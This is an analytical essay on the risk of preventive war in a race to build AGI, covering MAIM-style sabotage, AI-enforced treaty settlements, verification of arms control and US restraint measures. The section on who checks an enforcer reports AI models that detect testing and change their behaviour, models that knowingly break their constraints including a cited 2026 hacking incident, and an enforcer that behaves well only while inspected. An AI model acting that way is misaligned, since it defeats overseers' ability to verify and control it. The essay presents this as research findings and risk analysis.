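The danger of an attack is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. An attack is even more tempting if they think it would stop the rival without causing a general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the country that is behind can hope to catch up and is under less pressure to attack.

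A simple calculation shows how these variables interact. Suppose a leader considers domination by the rival and a general war equally disastrous. Let q be the chance that the rival will dominate if nobody interferes, s the chance that an attack stops it for good, and e the chance that an attack leads to a general war. Waiting carries a risk of disaster of q. Attacking reduces that risk only if

$$e + (1-e)(1-s)\,q < q$$

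The table gives the highest risk of general war at which an attack would still look safer than waiting.

| Believed chance that the rival will dominate (q) | If an attack has a 50% chance of stopping it | If an attack has a 10% chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |

The result depends mostly on what the leader believes. A sceptical leader would almost never attack, while a convinced one would accept a terrible risk even when the attack would probably fail. The calculation leaves out the leader's moral scruples, the damage from an attack that stays limited, and the option of negotiating instead. Mueller also notes that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. Including these factors would lower the numbers.

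An attack that only delayed the rival would be worth less than the table suggests, unless the attacker expected to use the time to catch up or negotiate. A year's delay might be decisive for a country six months behind but worth little to one five years behind.

The RAND study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The published summary of the later edition, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same ranking. This may be because a state that already has AGI can see what the technology does and may have better weapons to attack with, while a state without it has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger. If this is right, the danger continues after one country wins the race, because the winner may then attack whoever is about to catch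 up.

### Reasons for restraint, and their limits

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that leaders would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they cannot be sure that an attack would eliminate the rival's programme. Both leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other to stop what looks like harmless computer research. In support, they cite a 2025 post by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*.

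China might also prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could follow closely behind, steal or copy what American companies discover, and expect to use it more effectively. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy work that China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

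These reasons could weaken as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence would do little to prevent an attack once they had seen convincing evidence of it. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also turn a crisis over the island into a war.

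Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare better, but according to the RAND analysis they may also become more willing to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He adds that the American government has relatively little influence over this, because AI companies have strong incentives to make dramatic claims that attract investors.

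Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor way to manage this, because they could learn the truth during a crisis, when there is little time to check what they hear. It seems more useful to give them accurate advice about what AI cannot do, including Fearon's reasons for doubting that a disarming strike would work.

### The assumptions behind a race

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want the United States to build it first usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. If so, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival and consider attacking it before it succeeds.

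Superintelligence would give its first owner this kind of advantage only if it increased military power too quickly for rivals to keep up through their own projects, and also undermined nuclear deterrence. The optimistic case for racing therefore depends on the scenario in which rivals have the most to fear.

A rival would have options between submission and an all-out nuclear attack. Katzke and Futerman think it might try a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear methods could make an attack more likely, because a leader might expect them to provoke a weaker response.

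They allow three exceptions. A rival might not realize how important superintelligence is, though this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The leading state might keep its project secret, which seems nearly impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might believe it can win the race and so prefer competing to fighting, but this requires a close race, which the United States could not count on winning.

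The conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap* depends on both governments sharing the same beliefs. If American leaders expect a decisive advantage and Chinese leaders do not, the United States might race without provoking an attack, at least for a while. Attacking also makes sense only if it is likely to work. Even so, the paper exposes an inconsistency in plans that expect the winner to gain total dominance while everyone else waits peacefully. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, adds that a country's own choices affect whether its rival races. A programme meant to protect against an arms race could therefore help start one.

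Fearon rejects the assumption behind the trap. If AI cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent, the state that develops advanced AI first gains no decisive military advantage over another nuclear power, so states have less reason to race or to attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating response.

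Under MAIM, each power threatens to sabotage any rival's project that seems aimed at dominance. A rival that built a superintelligence would have everyone else at its mercy if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so other states have a reason to stop the project either way. They might first secretly disrupt the AI's training and, if that failed, physically destroy the equipment. Because each government expects this response, none tries for dominance. The proposal also includes controls on the spread of advanced chips and continued investment in a country's own AI.

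If MAIM worked, it would ease the commitment problem. The weaker state would not have to trust a promise about how the stronger one would use superintelligence, because it could stop the project first. But the weaker state would have to detect the project in time, recognize when it had become too dangerous, and stop it without starting a general war.

### Whether the threat could work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) are among the critics of the proposal. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr has since restated their main objections. According to the less pessimistic IAPS paper, China would probably have time to notice and respond if the transition took months or years, although a breakthrough in algorithms might take it by surprise.

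Even a government with good intelligence would have trouble deciding when to strike. The deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba was a distinct event that spies could photograph, whereas AI improves through many small steps. A government that strikes early may start a war over a project that was never going to produce superintelligence, but if it waits too long, the rival may already be able to defend itself. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that any side that reached superintelligence before being hit could prevent the threatened attack. The threat could therefore encourage a state to hurry and hide its work.

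Declaring a clear limit might help. According to Mueller, "redlines" of any kind make a threat more credible, but they also show an opponent how far it can safely go. An AI developer might stay just below a declared limit on computing power and make up the difference with better algorithms.

The RAND critics also doubt that sabotage would work, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can partly answer this, because their proposal does not require a bombing campaign. Interfering with one important training run could delay a project without destroying the data centre. But small, deniable attacks probably do less damage, as Mueller observes, while large ones are easier to trace and more likely to bring retaliation.

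MAIM also conflicts with a common recommendation for preventing attacks. The RAND study of preventive attack advises countries to spread their computing across several well-protected sites, so that an attacker cannot stop the whole programme by destroying a few. But MAIM needs both sides to remain vulnerable to sabotage. The United States could leave its AI industry exposed to reassure China, but the private companies that own most of it might refuse, and the industry would also be exposed to other attackers.

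The threat of retaliatory sabotage may not deter a state that is losing the AI race. Mueller compares such an exchange to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If both countries lose a year of progress, the one that was behind loses less than the one that was about to win. A threat of more severe punishment might deter it better but would be less credible, because carrying it out could lead to a wider war.

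The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. Each government would watch the other's AI programme closely and might mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage or a routine expansion for a bid for dominance. Rehman and colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first futile. Under MAIM, both sides would have to keep a first strike ready at all times.

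Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will act to disable a rival's AI project if it moves towards a monopoly on superintelligence. If so, rejecting their strategy, MAIM, would not remove the danger of such attacks. Root's model of the AI race gives this some support, since its basic version ends in mutual sabotage. But mutual sabotage is a failure of deterrence, because both states carry out attacks that MAIM is meant to make unnecessary. The proposal is more convincing as a warning about how frightened states might behave than as a plan for keeping them at peace.

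### Making attack less useful

Under Mazarr's proposed alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would watch each other's AI progress closely, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Above all, they would protect their infrastructure and wider societies against AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without depending on winning the race or slowing it down.

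Much of this would be worth doing even if the other side refused to cooperate. Protecting a data centre doesn't threaten anyone the way a new missile does, and a stronger command network reduces the fear of a disarming strike. These measures would also make a limited attack less likely to succeed. In the table, a leader who sees a 30% chance of domination would accept up to an 18% risk of war for an attack with a 50% chance of success, but only 4% if the chance of success were 10%.

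Mazarr's plan fits a gradual transition best. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country overwhelming power. He also thinks that neither American nor Chinese officials currently believe they are approaching a sudden strategic defeat, though he accepts that this could change if a clear threshold appeared. If one did, a promise not to attack would be hard to trust, because the state that expected to lose would have the strongest reason to break it. Resilience would also do less to restrain that state's leader. In the table, an attack still looks worthwhile at a 47% risk of general war when the chance of domination is 90%, and a leader who could no longer stop the rival with limited sabotage might consider a much larger strike.

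## The case that AI could make a lasting settlement possible

A state that pulls far ahead in AI might no longer want to keep promises it made when it was weaker. *Freeing Thucydides*, the forum post that predicts either a single dominant power or a negotiated settlement, argues that AI could hold rivals to an agreement even after one of them wants to break it. The post came out of discussions at a retreat of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. It credits the central idea to Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research.

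The argument has five steps:

1. War and arming are wasteful, so there is nearly always a deal that both rivals would prefer.
2. They fail to make such deals, or to keep them, because nobody can check what each side claims and punish whoever cheats.
3. AI systems with control over weapons could do both, following fixed rules indefinitely.
4. Rivals would then give up hard power, meaning military force, in return for guaranteed shares of what they want.
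5. Small deals would grow into a comprehensive one, because states that trust the arrangement gain by taking every weapon off the table for good.

The result would be a single body with a monopoly on force, which writers on AI call a singleton. It would not die and would have no outside rival, so it could last forever. The post treats whether that would be good as a separate question.

### What an enforcer would do

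To enforce a treaty between great powers, a human institution would need weapons that those powers would first have to hand over. A rival could bribe or threaten its officials, and later officials might reinterpret its rules. An AI might still apply the original rules after a hundred years.

An enforcer could also assess a country's strength without revealing its secret plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War, an AI inspector could have studied Japan's plans, told Russia only how likely Japan was to win, and deleted everything else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions such deletion as something an AI system could credibly commit to. This kind of inspection would undercut the finding that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when strength is secret, because the finding assumes nobody can check whether a side is bluffing.

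*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which penalize breaking a promise, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. Sanctions are a soft device and stop working against a state too strong to punish. Handing weapons to an enforcer would be a hard one. Commitments can also be conditional, so that nobody has to go first. Some American states have pledged their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have done the same. Nuclear powers could make a similar pledge to hand over their missiles.

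But the same ability could make war more likely. A government could put its missiles under an AI with orders to fire if a rival entered disputed territory, and give up its own power to cancel the order. If the rival had made an incompatible commitment, neither could back down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship in this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, also lists great-power conflict among the possible results when high-stakes negotiations fail. Binding threats may well come before a settlement, because a government can make a threat without any other government's agreement.

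### Building the enforcer together

The idea of AIs binding themselves to each other long predates the post. In *trade or merge?*, the programmer Wei Dai (2008) likened two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies, which can either trade or merge. Trading requires them to negotiate and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of that work but leaves the owners with managers and staff to supervise. Dai thought AIs could merge without permanent supervision by building a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then transferring everything they owned to it. Each would have to check the new AI only while building it, which he expected to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

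Two states might have their AI systems negotiate the rules and how much each side's interests count. They would then train a successor at a site both can monitor, and each side would inspect its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The states would keep the weights in joint custody, for example by encrypting them and splitting the key, so that neither could change the system alone. Finally, they would transfer control of their weapons to the system.

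Whichever side transfers first is exposed if the other holds back. One answer from later discussions of merging is to program the successor to serve the side that has transferred until the other does too. The other side then gains nothing by holding back, if the transferred weapons are enough to protect their former owner.

Dai also considered minds that could not merge but could rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. He asked who would do the checking once only two minds were left. A contest between the United States and China would face this problem from the start, because it would have only two sides.

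Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers whether a world with several AI powers might unify by treaty. Rendall and colleagues cite the book, along with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, for the idea that AGI could let countries make binding commitments. Rendall and colleagues expect new opportunities for coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation.

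Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, which argues that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that people could live safely beside far more capable robots if both used the same law. If the robots did not need law, humans would lose that protection. A settlement among AIs could therefore end war but leave humans with very little.

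Commenters questioned whether merging would be so easy. Today's neural networks do not contain a separate formula for their goals, so there may be nothing to average. This matters less if two AIs can negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it. Commenters also argued that a program that can copy itself anywhere may be harder to punish than a person with a body.

### Who checks the enforcer?

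The post concedes that every means of verification must itself be verified. Reading a model's weights does not reveal how it will behave, and one side could secretly sabotage a jointly trained successor. Rendall and colleagues report that current advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. They also report that some models knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, citing, among other evidence, an investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An AI enforcer that behaved well during inspection but differently once it controlled the missiles would be catastrophic for everyone.

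The post replies that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because continued rivalry may be much worse than an imperfectly verified agreement. If a leader sees a 20% chance that rivalry will end in war or domination, a deal with a 5% chance that the other side cheats successfully would be a large improvement. According to the post, advanced AIs will also probably have better ways of checking each other than humans ever had, and large-scale concealment is hard.

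That reply is persuasive if both sides can estimate the risk and have AI of similar quality. If one country's systems were a year ahead, they might hide a flaw in the successor that the other country's systems could not find. The weaker side would then have to trust the stronger one, which is the problem the enforcer was supposed to solve. Missing such a flaw would also be worse than missing a violation of an arms-control treaty, because a state that corrupts the enforcer gains control of everyone's missiles, while one that cheats on a treaty may gain a few dozen.

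Even an honest enforcer could have difficulty enforcing a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an Institute for Law & AI paper on agents designed to obey treaties, lists intrusive monitoring, the continued enforcement of promises to share AI's benefits, and the exploitation of legal loopholes as significant obstacles. An AI told to stop any country from building missiles would have to decide whether a space rocket counted as one. If it followed the treaty's words exactly, it might miss the threat, but room for judgement would give it more power than the signatories had expected.

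### When goals conflict outright

Some disputes have no useful compromise. Two governments might each want the enforcer to follow their own constitution, and a blend of the two might satisfy neither. For such cases the post suggests a lottery weighted by each side's strength, as in the earlier example of the disputed territory.

Without an enforcer, a lottery can make things worse for the weaker side. A state with an 80% chance of winning a war could enter a lottery with the same odds and, if it lost, fight anyway. Its overall chance of winning would rise to 96%. An enforcer that already held the weapons would prevent the state from fighting after it lost the lottery.

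The lottery also fails if the parties want to hurt each other, because damage from war is then no longer a pure loss. The post calls this exception fairly contrived. That may be true of total hostility, but milder hostility isn't rare, and it narrows the range of splits both sides would accept. In the same example, that range is 20 percentage points without hostility. It falls to about 7 points if each side values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself, and disappears if each side values the two equally.

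### Would abundance make conquest pointless?

An enforcer would have an easier job if rivals had less to fight about. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that when technology greatly expands what people can produce, cooperation becomes a safer way to gain than fighting. His term combines "utopia" with "Pareto-preferred", which he uses for futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer. A 2024 article with the same title adds that the prospect of greatly expanded resources can weaken the motive for conflict even if dividing them remains zero-sum. The prospect changes people's incentives only if they understand it in advance.

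This follows if extra wealth matters less and less to those who already have a lot. Suppose a government values resources x at ln(1 + x). It can share the total equally with a rival or fight for all of it, and losing would leave it with nothing. Ignoring the damage from war, it should fight only if its chance of winning exceeds

$$\frac{\ln(1+R/2)}{\ln(1+R)}$$

where R is the total. When R is 1, the threshold is about 58%. When R is 1,000, it is 90%. A government that already expects 500 units has little reason to risk them for another 500.

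A government that values each extra unit of wealth as much as the last, or that cares only about its share, would still fight whenever its odds of winning were better than even, however rich it was. Growth also cannot produce a second Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues say that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they also cite a paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal which argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

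MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. That progress could make everyone rich enough to share, but if it is uneven, it could also produce the sudden shifts in power that cause preventive wars.

### Whether leaders would hand over power

Governments might forbid their AI systems to bargain with foreign ones. According to the post, leaders could get around such a ban by negotiating themselves or using other AI systems, unless the country had already used AI to permanently commit itself to not making deals. That seems right about leaders who want an agreement, but it doesn't address leaders who expect to win without one.

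Leaders would also have to trust the result. According to the post, AI may by then already be running much of their armed forces and economies, so a president would hear why a settlement was better than the alternative from systems he or she relied on every day. The president would not need to follow the details or trust the systems completely.

*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, is more cautious about mediation. It calls AI-assisted peacemaking a long shot that is worth exploring because the benefits could be huge. It argues that a mediator must first be able to form a plan that one party finds acceptable and the other can understand. It also describes a tension between fairness and success, since a party may reject a fair plan that it finds unappealing. A leader might let AI manage supply lines without understanding how it worked, but giving up the nuclear arsenal because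 of an explanation nobody could follow would be much harder to defend at home.

People also trust a domestic system partly because they can switch it off. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that a "corrigible" AI, one that humans can shut down or change, would seemingly be unable to merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way. Likewise, if a government can alter its AI whenever it likes, the AI's promises in a treaty are no more reliable than the government's.

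*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a check on the enforcer. An international body would control access to computing power and models, while states would keep collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, the option to intervene alone. This guards against tyranny by the body but weakens the guarantee that the settlement will hold. If either of two powers could use the switch alone, either could escape the deal, but if both had to agree, the switch would be useless to a state that the enforcer was mistreating for the other's benefit.

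### The American and European precedents

*Freeing Thucydides* gives two examples of states creating an enforcer above themselves: the American states, which gave a federal government control of hard power, and the members of the European Union, which gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation.

The American case is the closer one, and it failed badly once. The Constitution took effect in 1789, and eleven states tried to leave the Union in 1860 and 1861. More than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. The states had kept their militias, while the federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. An AI that held all the weapons would be much harder to defy than the federal government was.

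Fear for the future of slavery, rather than weak enforcement, made the South want to leave. The free states were growing faster, and slaveholders doubted that a federal government they no longer controlled would go on protecting slavery. Joining a federation had turned the states' commitment problem into a contest over who controlled the enforcer. An AI with fixed rules might avoid that contest, because no election could change its instructions. But the states were also unusually well suited to union. When they united, they had just fought a war on the same side, and none was a great power with a nuclear deterrent to give up.

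The European Union shows how small agreements can accumulate. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly to make another war between them materially impossible. Over the following decades, further treaties added a common market, a stronger court and, for most members, a currency. But the members kept their armies, and in 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty that would have pooled them. American troops and the NATO alliance protected most of western Europe throughout. Members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020. The Union is good evidence that former enemies will accept outside enforcement of economic rules, but only weak evidence that they would hand over their weapons.

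The post's fifth step therefore needs more support. One trade deal may lead to another, but disarmament has a point at which a state can no longer retaliate against an attack. Until then, the state can leave if the arrangement goes wrong, so it might accept every earlier reduction in its weapons and refuse the one that would end its ability to retaliate.

### Whom the settlement would serve

The American founding also illustrates the danger of enforcing rules permanently. The Constitution of 1787 required the return of people who escaped from slavery. If an AI had been given those rules then, with a guarantee that it would never change them, it might still be enforcing them today.

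*Freeing Thucydides* accepts that a settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made, and that bad goals could become permanent. In a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes revise their values. That would reduce the risk of making today's mistakes permanent, but it would also make the systems poor guarantors, since a state would be unlikely to give up its missiles if the system enforcing the settlement might later be persuaded to stop protecting it. Fixing only a few rules about weapons and leaving culture and politics open could reduce this tension. *Freeing Thucydides* mentions this possibility but says it depends on what the parties want.

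The settlement may have very few parties. According to the post, if AI systems are personally loyal to political leaders, the leaders of the major powers could take everyone else's property and make the arrangement permanent. Their own citizens might have little power to resist. *How to make the future better* argues that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. Partly for this reason, it favours a multilateral AGI project or a larger role in the chip supply chain for democracies other than the United States.

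Countries outside the bargain would have similar worries. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* observes that efficient bargaining need not be fair and typically rewards each party in proportion to what it had at the start. It suggests this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows enormously. A small country with no advanced AI would have to hope that the large ones included it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could prevent a war between them and still amount to joint domination of most of the world.

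### Whether the deal or the attack comes first

*Freeing Thucydides* gives no date for when an enforcer could be ready. It says that the AI need not be superhuman and that "a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice". The systems would have to be capable of holding weapons, and governments would have to trust them before any government concluded that it had to attack.

Expecting an enforcer to arrive soon might itself keep the peace, but only if the declining state could still get a good enough deal. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state has a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 10% chance from next year. Suppose it knows that an enforcer will be ready next year and will guarantee whatever split of the prize the two sides agree on then. The table assumes that both sides would lose the same amount from a war.

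| Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Guaranteed share needed to prevent war | Largest share available after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 44% | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% | 50% |

If war would do little damage, an enforcer that arrives after the shift in power is too late, even if both sides know it is coming, because the stronger state would no longer have a reason to offer 44%. The two sides would have to agree on the shares while they were still close to equal. If war would be very destructive, a later deal can work, because the declining state needs a much smaller share and could bargain for more. Nuclear deterrence could therefore give the two sides time to reach a settlement, if it holds through the transition.

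The prospects for a settlement also depend on how far apart the leading countries are in AI. *The Polarity Problem* starts from the idea that one actor will probably dominate if the first power-seeking AGI gains power quickly compared with the delay before the second appears, but warns that this is too vague to yield a probability. Still, a long delay would hurt the chances of a settlement, because the leader would have less reason to share and the follower's AI would be unable to check the leader's work.

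Patell and Guest think that if rivals were very confident the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against them, credible restraint would be difficult and might need technical breakthroughs. But they consider it more realistic that rivals would be unsure, in which case limited reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. An enforcer would then not be needed at the outset, and its builders would have more time.

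*Freeing Thucydides* concedes much of the timing objection. It accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate, because rivals who saw one country approaching a decisive lead would want to bargain while they still could. The post adds that they might make threats instead, which could start a war. It also allows that making deals, verifying them and building trust could all be slow, and that one actor might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. The post gives reasons to think a settlement could work once the tools exist, but no comparable argument that they will exist in time, so it doesn't settle the question, raised in the replies, of whether coordination will improve quickly enough.

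## Agreements short of a settlement: verification and restraint

A settlement enforced by AI may be many years away, and smaller agreements could make those years safer. Cutting the annual risk of a large war from 3% to 2% would lower the ten-year risk from 26% to 18%. Rivals might agree to limit the size of AI training runs, keep AI out of certain weapons or leave each other's data centres alone. But each side would need a way to check the other's compliance, and rival governments have seldom agreed on one.

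### Why arms control is rare

Arming, like war, wastes resources that a deal could save. Yet governments rarely make such deals, and they spent about 2.2% of world output on their armed forces in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state that meant to comply could let inspectors in.

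Inspectors may learn too much. A visit to check a military base for banned missiles, for example, also shows them how to attack it. A workable deal has to give inspectors a good chance of catching a cheat without giving their government a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the deal fails even though both sides would gain from it.

Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had nothing to hide but believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weakness, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful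 arms limits of that period covered battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War treaties also covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how good the monitoring has to be. Let λ be the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds before the other side next receives information about it, and τ the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Let G be what the cheater gains from success compared with getting caught, k the cost of trying, and S the total value the two sides save by keeping the deal. With a discount factor d, a deal without inspections can hold if

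$$d\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; d\lambda G - k$$

The left side is the largest reward for compliance that a cheater would expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The table uses invented values of S = 1, G = 8, k = 0.1 and d = 0.95.

| Chance that cheating succeeds before the next check (λ) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | No deal holds, even with certain detection |

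The bottom row is the worrying one for AI. If a secret project could produce a decisive breakthrough between two checks, discovering it afterwards would help little. More frequent checks would lower λ, so an agreement on fast-moving AI might need almost continuous monitoring. But this monitoring would expose more of the inspected country's secrets.

Vaynman's 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can make arms control possible between adversaries.

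### Why AI is especially hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 weapon technologies to find out which ones states manage to control. They looked at how easily outsiders can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals possible with limited inspections |
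| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: needs intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no deals |

They call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone" and place AI there in their 2025 chapter for the Perry World House collection. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking an advanced AI model might have to see its algorithms, training data and uses, which could reveal both war plans and trade secrets. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

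AI could also make other weapons harder to control. An uncrewed warship needs no cabins, so it could look like an ordinary cargo ship until it fired. Retraining the software might turn a fleet of farm drones into a military fleet within hours.

The chapter's solution is to make military uses of AI easier to recognize rather than try to control AI in general. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards. Military systems might carry a cryptographic marker, run on special chips, stay on isolated networks or keep a record of their reasoning that people can follow. Members would audit each other and refuse to supply advanced military AI to countries that did not adopt the same rules. Rocketry is a rough precedent. In the 1960s, American and Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same kinds of launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the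 launchers were still above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and can refuse to buy from firms that ignore the standards. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also take over some of the enforcement, as customs agencies do under the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market.

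The cartel would work only if cheating brought small, brief advantages. In particular, the first country to build AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. The rules also must not weaken companies by forcing them to reveal secrets. The chapter also assumes that the leading countries reach major milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs become public. These assumptions suit a slow, close race, but they exclude a sudden shift in power, which is the most dangerous case.

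A missing marker also doesn't prove that a system is civilian, because a cheat would leave the marker off a military one. Auditors would still have to examine some unmarked systems, and would again risk exposing secrets. The cartel might still be useful for conventional weapons, where mistaking a warship for a freighter, or the reverse, could turn a crisis into a battle.

### How the United States could show restraint

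Patell and Guest want the United States to show unilaterally that it would not threaten other states' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They think this would serve American interests, since a preventive war with China would badly harm the United States even if it won.

To be convincing, a promise would have to hold even after American power had increased enormously. A penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown a hundredfold. Presidents also leave office, and a leader with benign intentions might lose them once dominance became possible.

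Gestures that require a sacrifice don't solve this. An aggressive government would be just as willing to make the sacrifice, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate. A public promise is better, since breaking it damages the country's reputation. But in Patell and Guest's model, the penalty for breaking a promise deters an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to a rival and won, and other countries might be too weak to punish the United States.

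Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, which range from ordinary diplomacy to mechanisms that nobody has built.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact gives evidence of American aims | Insincere statements cost nothing |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | The models should refuse to help destroy another state | Training doesn't always work, and officials could remove the rule |
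| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Rivals can judge them by what they did before | They may change their minds or lose their jobs |
| More congressional control over war and covert action | A surprise attack becomes politically harder | Congress has failed to pass several similar bills |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | New AI weapons face more scrutiny | The change may suggest that such weapons are coming |
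| Holding valuable assets in escrow abroad | The holder can keep or destroy them after an American attack | The stake may be too small to matter, or too large to accept |
| "Active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The United States could not use them to strike first | Either side might fool the sensors, and ordinary weapons would remain |
| Automatic loss of key systems after a first strike | The attack brings its own punishment | A false alarm could cripple the country's defences |

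Legal changes would need careful wording. A war powers bill proposed in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by autonomous systems that ended within hours.

AI chips may be the best asset to hold in escrow. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it then tried to destroy a rival, the host could seize or wreck the chips. To prevent this, American forces would have to capture the chips while attacking the rival, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone. Patell and Guest admit that this measure and the two below it in the table are far outside normal policy, and that the United States seems very unlikely to accept them today.

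Another way to rule out an attack would be to build AI without dangerous abilities, but an AI with general research skill can still develop new weapons. An AI that refused to design weapons might help build a successor that did not refuse. Preventing this would mean making a rule last across many generations of AI, and the same technique could make a bad rule permanent.

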